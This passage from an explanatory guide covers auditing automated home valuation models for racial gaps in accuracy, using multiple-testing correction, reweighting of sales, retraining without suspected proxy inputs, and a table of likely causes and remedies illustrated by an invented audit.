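Smith and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction in their county tests to limit the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the limit is 0.0025 for the smallest, 0.005 for the next, and so on up to 0.05. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. If the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03 and the rest are well above 0.05, only 0.001 and 0.004 count. Even after this correction, Smith and colleagues suspected that one surprising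 result might be a false positive.

A vendor that expects a gap in large undervaluations could also abuse the correction by adding dozens of unimportant tests, making that gap less likely to reach statistical significance. The auditor should therefore choose one or two main measures before seeing the data and publish the confidence interval for every result. An interval from −1 to +5 points means the sample was too small to rule out a serious gap.

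### Homes that never sell

An audit that uses sale prices can test only homes that sell, which may differ from the homes of owners who stay and borrow against them. Smith and colleagues compared sold homes with all assessed homes and found no significant differences in their main characteristics. They also reweighted the sales in ten randomly chosen counties so that each sale counted for more in areas where few homes sold. The results kept the same direction in all but one case, and 80% of the estimates remained statistically significant.

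The invented audit uses the same method. In the majority-Black tracts, 400 sales come from neighborhoods where 2% of homes sell each year, so each sale represents 50 homes. Another 800 come from neighborhoods where 8% sell, so each represents 12.5 homes. The mean absolute error is 14% in the slower neighborhoods and 10.7% in the busier ones. Weighting by homes instead of sales raises the overall error from 11.8% to 12.9%.

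Weighting can't correct for differences between sold and unsold houses on the same street. If owners usually renovate before selling, the unsold houses will be in worse condition, and the audit may underestimate how often the model overvalues them.

Refinance appraisals could fill part of this gap. Clear Capital's *A Lender’s Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* notes that homes being refinanced are typically not for sale and that most vendors can't see the appraised values, so their models can't copy them. But *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) reports that most research judges refinance appraisals against AVMs or updated past sale prices, so also using appraisals to test AVMs would make the argument circular. If appraisers undervalue homes in Black tracts, an accurate model will appear to overvalue them.

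A safer use of appraisals is to collect facts. The auditor could pay for inspections of 100 randomly chosen unsold homes in each group and compare their floor area and condition with the model's records. If the records are wrong for 30 homes in Black tracts and 10 in white ones, the model's valuations of unsold homes are probably less accurate in the Black tracts.

### Retraining the model without suspected proxies

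The steps so far need only the model's values, but finding out whether a particular input causes the gap requires the vendor's help or a replica of the model built from public data. The vendor trains one version with the input and one without it, using only sales from before the test period, and then values the same test homes with both. Because each home's peculiarities affect both valuations, much of the noise cancels out, and the comparison can detect smaller differences than a comparison between neighborhoods.

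The vendor in the invented audit suspects two inputs, tract unemployment and the share of renters. Both were among the most important in one of the San Antonio models.

| Version | Mean signed error, Black tracts | Mean signed error, white tracts | Mean absolute error, Black tracts | Mean absolute error, white tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.0% | −1.0% | 11.8% | 6.4% |
| Without unemployment and renters | −0.8% | −1.0% | 11.9% | 6.4% |
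| Without any data on location | +15.0% | −4.0% | 20.5% | 9.5% |
| Original plus better condition data and more past sales | −0.5% | −0.8% | 9.3% | 6.2% |

Deleting the two inputs changes almost nothing, but they could still be harmful, because other inputs may carry the same information. The vendor can check by training a second model to predict each tract's Black share from the remaining inputs. If it predicts almost as well as a model that also uses the two deleted inputs, the deletion did not remove the racial information.

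Removing everything related to location makes the valuations worse for both groups. Homes in the Black tracts now look 15% overvalued because the model no longer accounts for the lower prices there.

The last version is the most useful to borrowers. It adds information instead of removing it, and it reduces the error in Black tracts without increasing it in white ones.

### Likely causes and what to do about them

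The same overall gap can have several causes, and the pattern of errors helps to separate them.

| Pattern in Black tracts | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Values too low on average, even compared with equally cheap white tracts | Comparable sales from poorer areas, or training on low appraisals | Change how the model chooses sales, or retrain it without appraised values |
| Cheap homes overvalued in Black and white tracts alike | Too little detail, which pulls values toward the average | Add property and location data |
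| Correct on average, but with a wider spread | Few recent sales, or missing data on condition | Collect better data, and order a second valuation for uncertain cases |
| Scores higher than accuracy justifies | A vendor set the scores using the whole market | Recalculate the scores using local errors |
| Gap appears only in values from before listing | The model copies asking prices once it has them | Use the earlier values to set limits for home equity loans |
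| More homes without a value | Missing records or strict cutoffs | Try another model, or have the lender pay for the appraisal |
| Equal model errors, but unequal final values | Staff decisions after the model runs | Write down who gets a second valuation |

The causes in the table are starting points for further tests. HouseCanary, for example, argues that vendors should not train models on appraised values. A vendor whose model uses them can test whether they cause a gap by retraining the model without them. If the signed error in Black tracts moves from −6% to −2% while the error in white tracts stays the same, the appraisals were probably responsible for most of the gap.

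The invented audit found a wider spread, inflated confidence scores and many homes without a valuation. The vendor should start with the condition data and past sales, since the retraining test has shown that they help. It should also recalculate the confidence scores, which will not make any valuation more accurate but will let the lender know which ones it can't rely on.

Until the vendor fixes the model, the lender could use a different one in the tracts where this one does badly. AVMetrics sells lenders a table of preferred AVMs. Kennedy says using it leaves fewer homes without a value and reduces overvaluation. The lender should ask whether it also reduces undervaluation in Black tracts, because a model that overvalues fewer homes may do so by undervaluing more.

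The auditor then tests the new version on later sales, since the vendor may have tuned it to the old ones. Suppose the mean absolute error in majority-Black tracts falls from 11.8% to 9%, but the share of homes for which the model gives no value rises from 14% to 25%. Some of the improvement may have come from leaving out the homes that are hardest to value. To find out, the auditor also runs the old version on the later sales and compares the two versions' errors on the homes that both valued.
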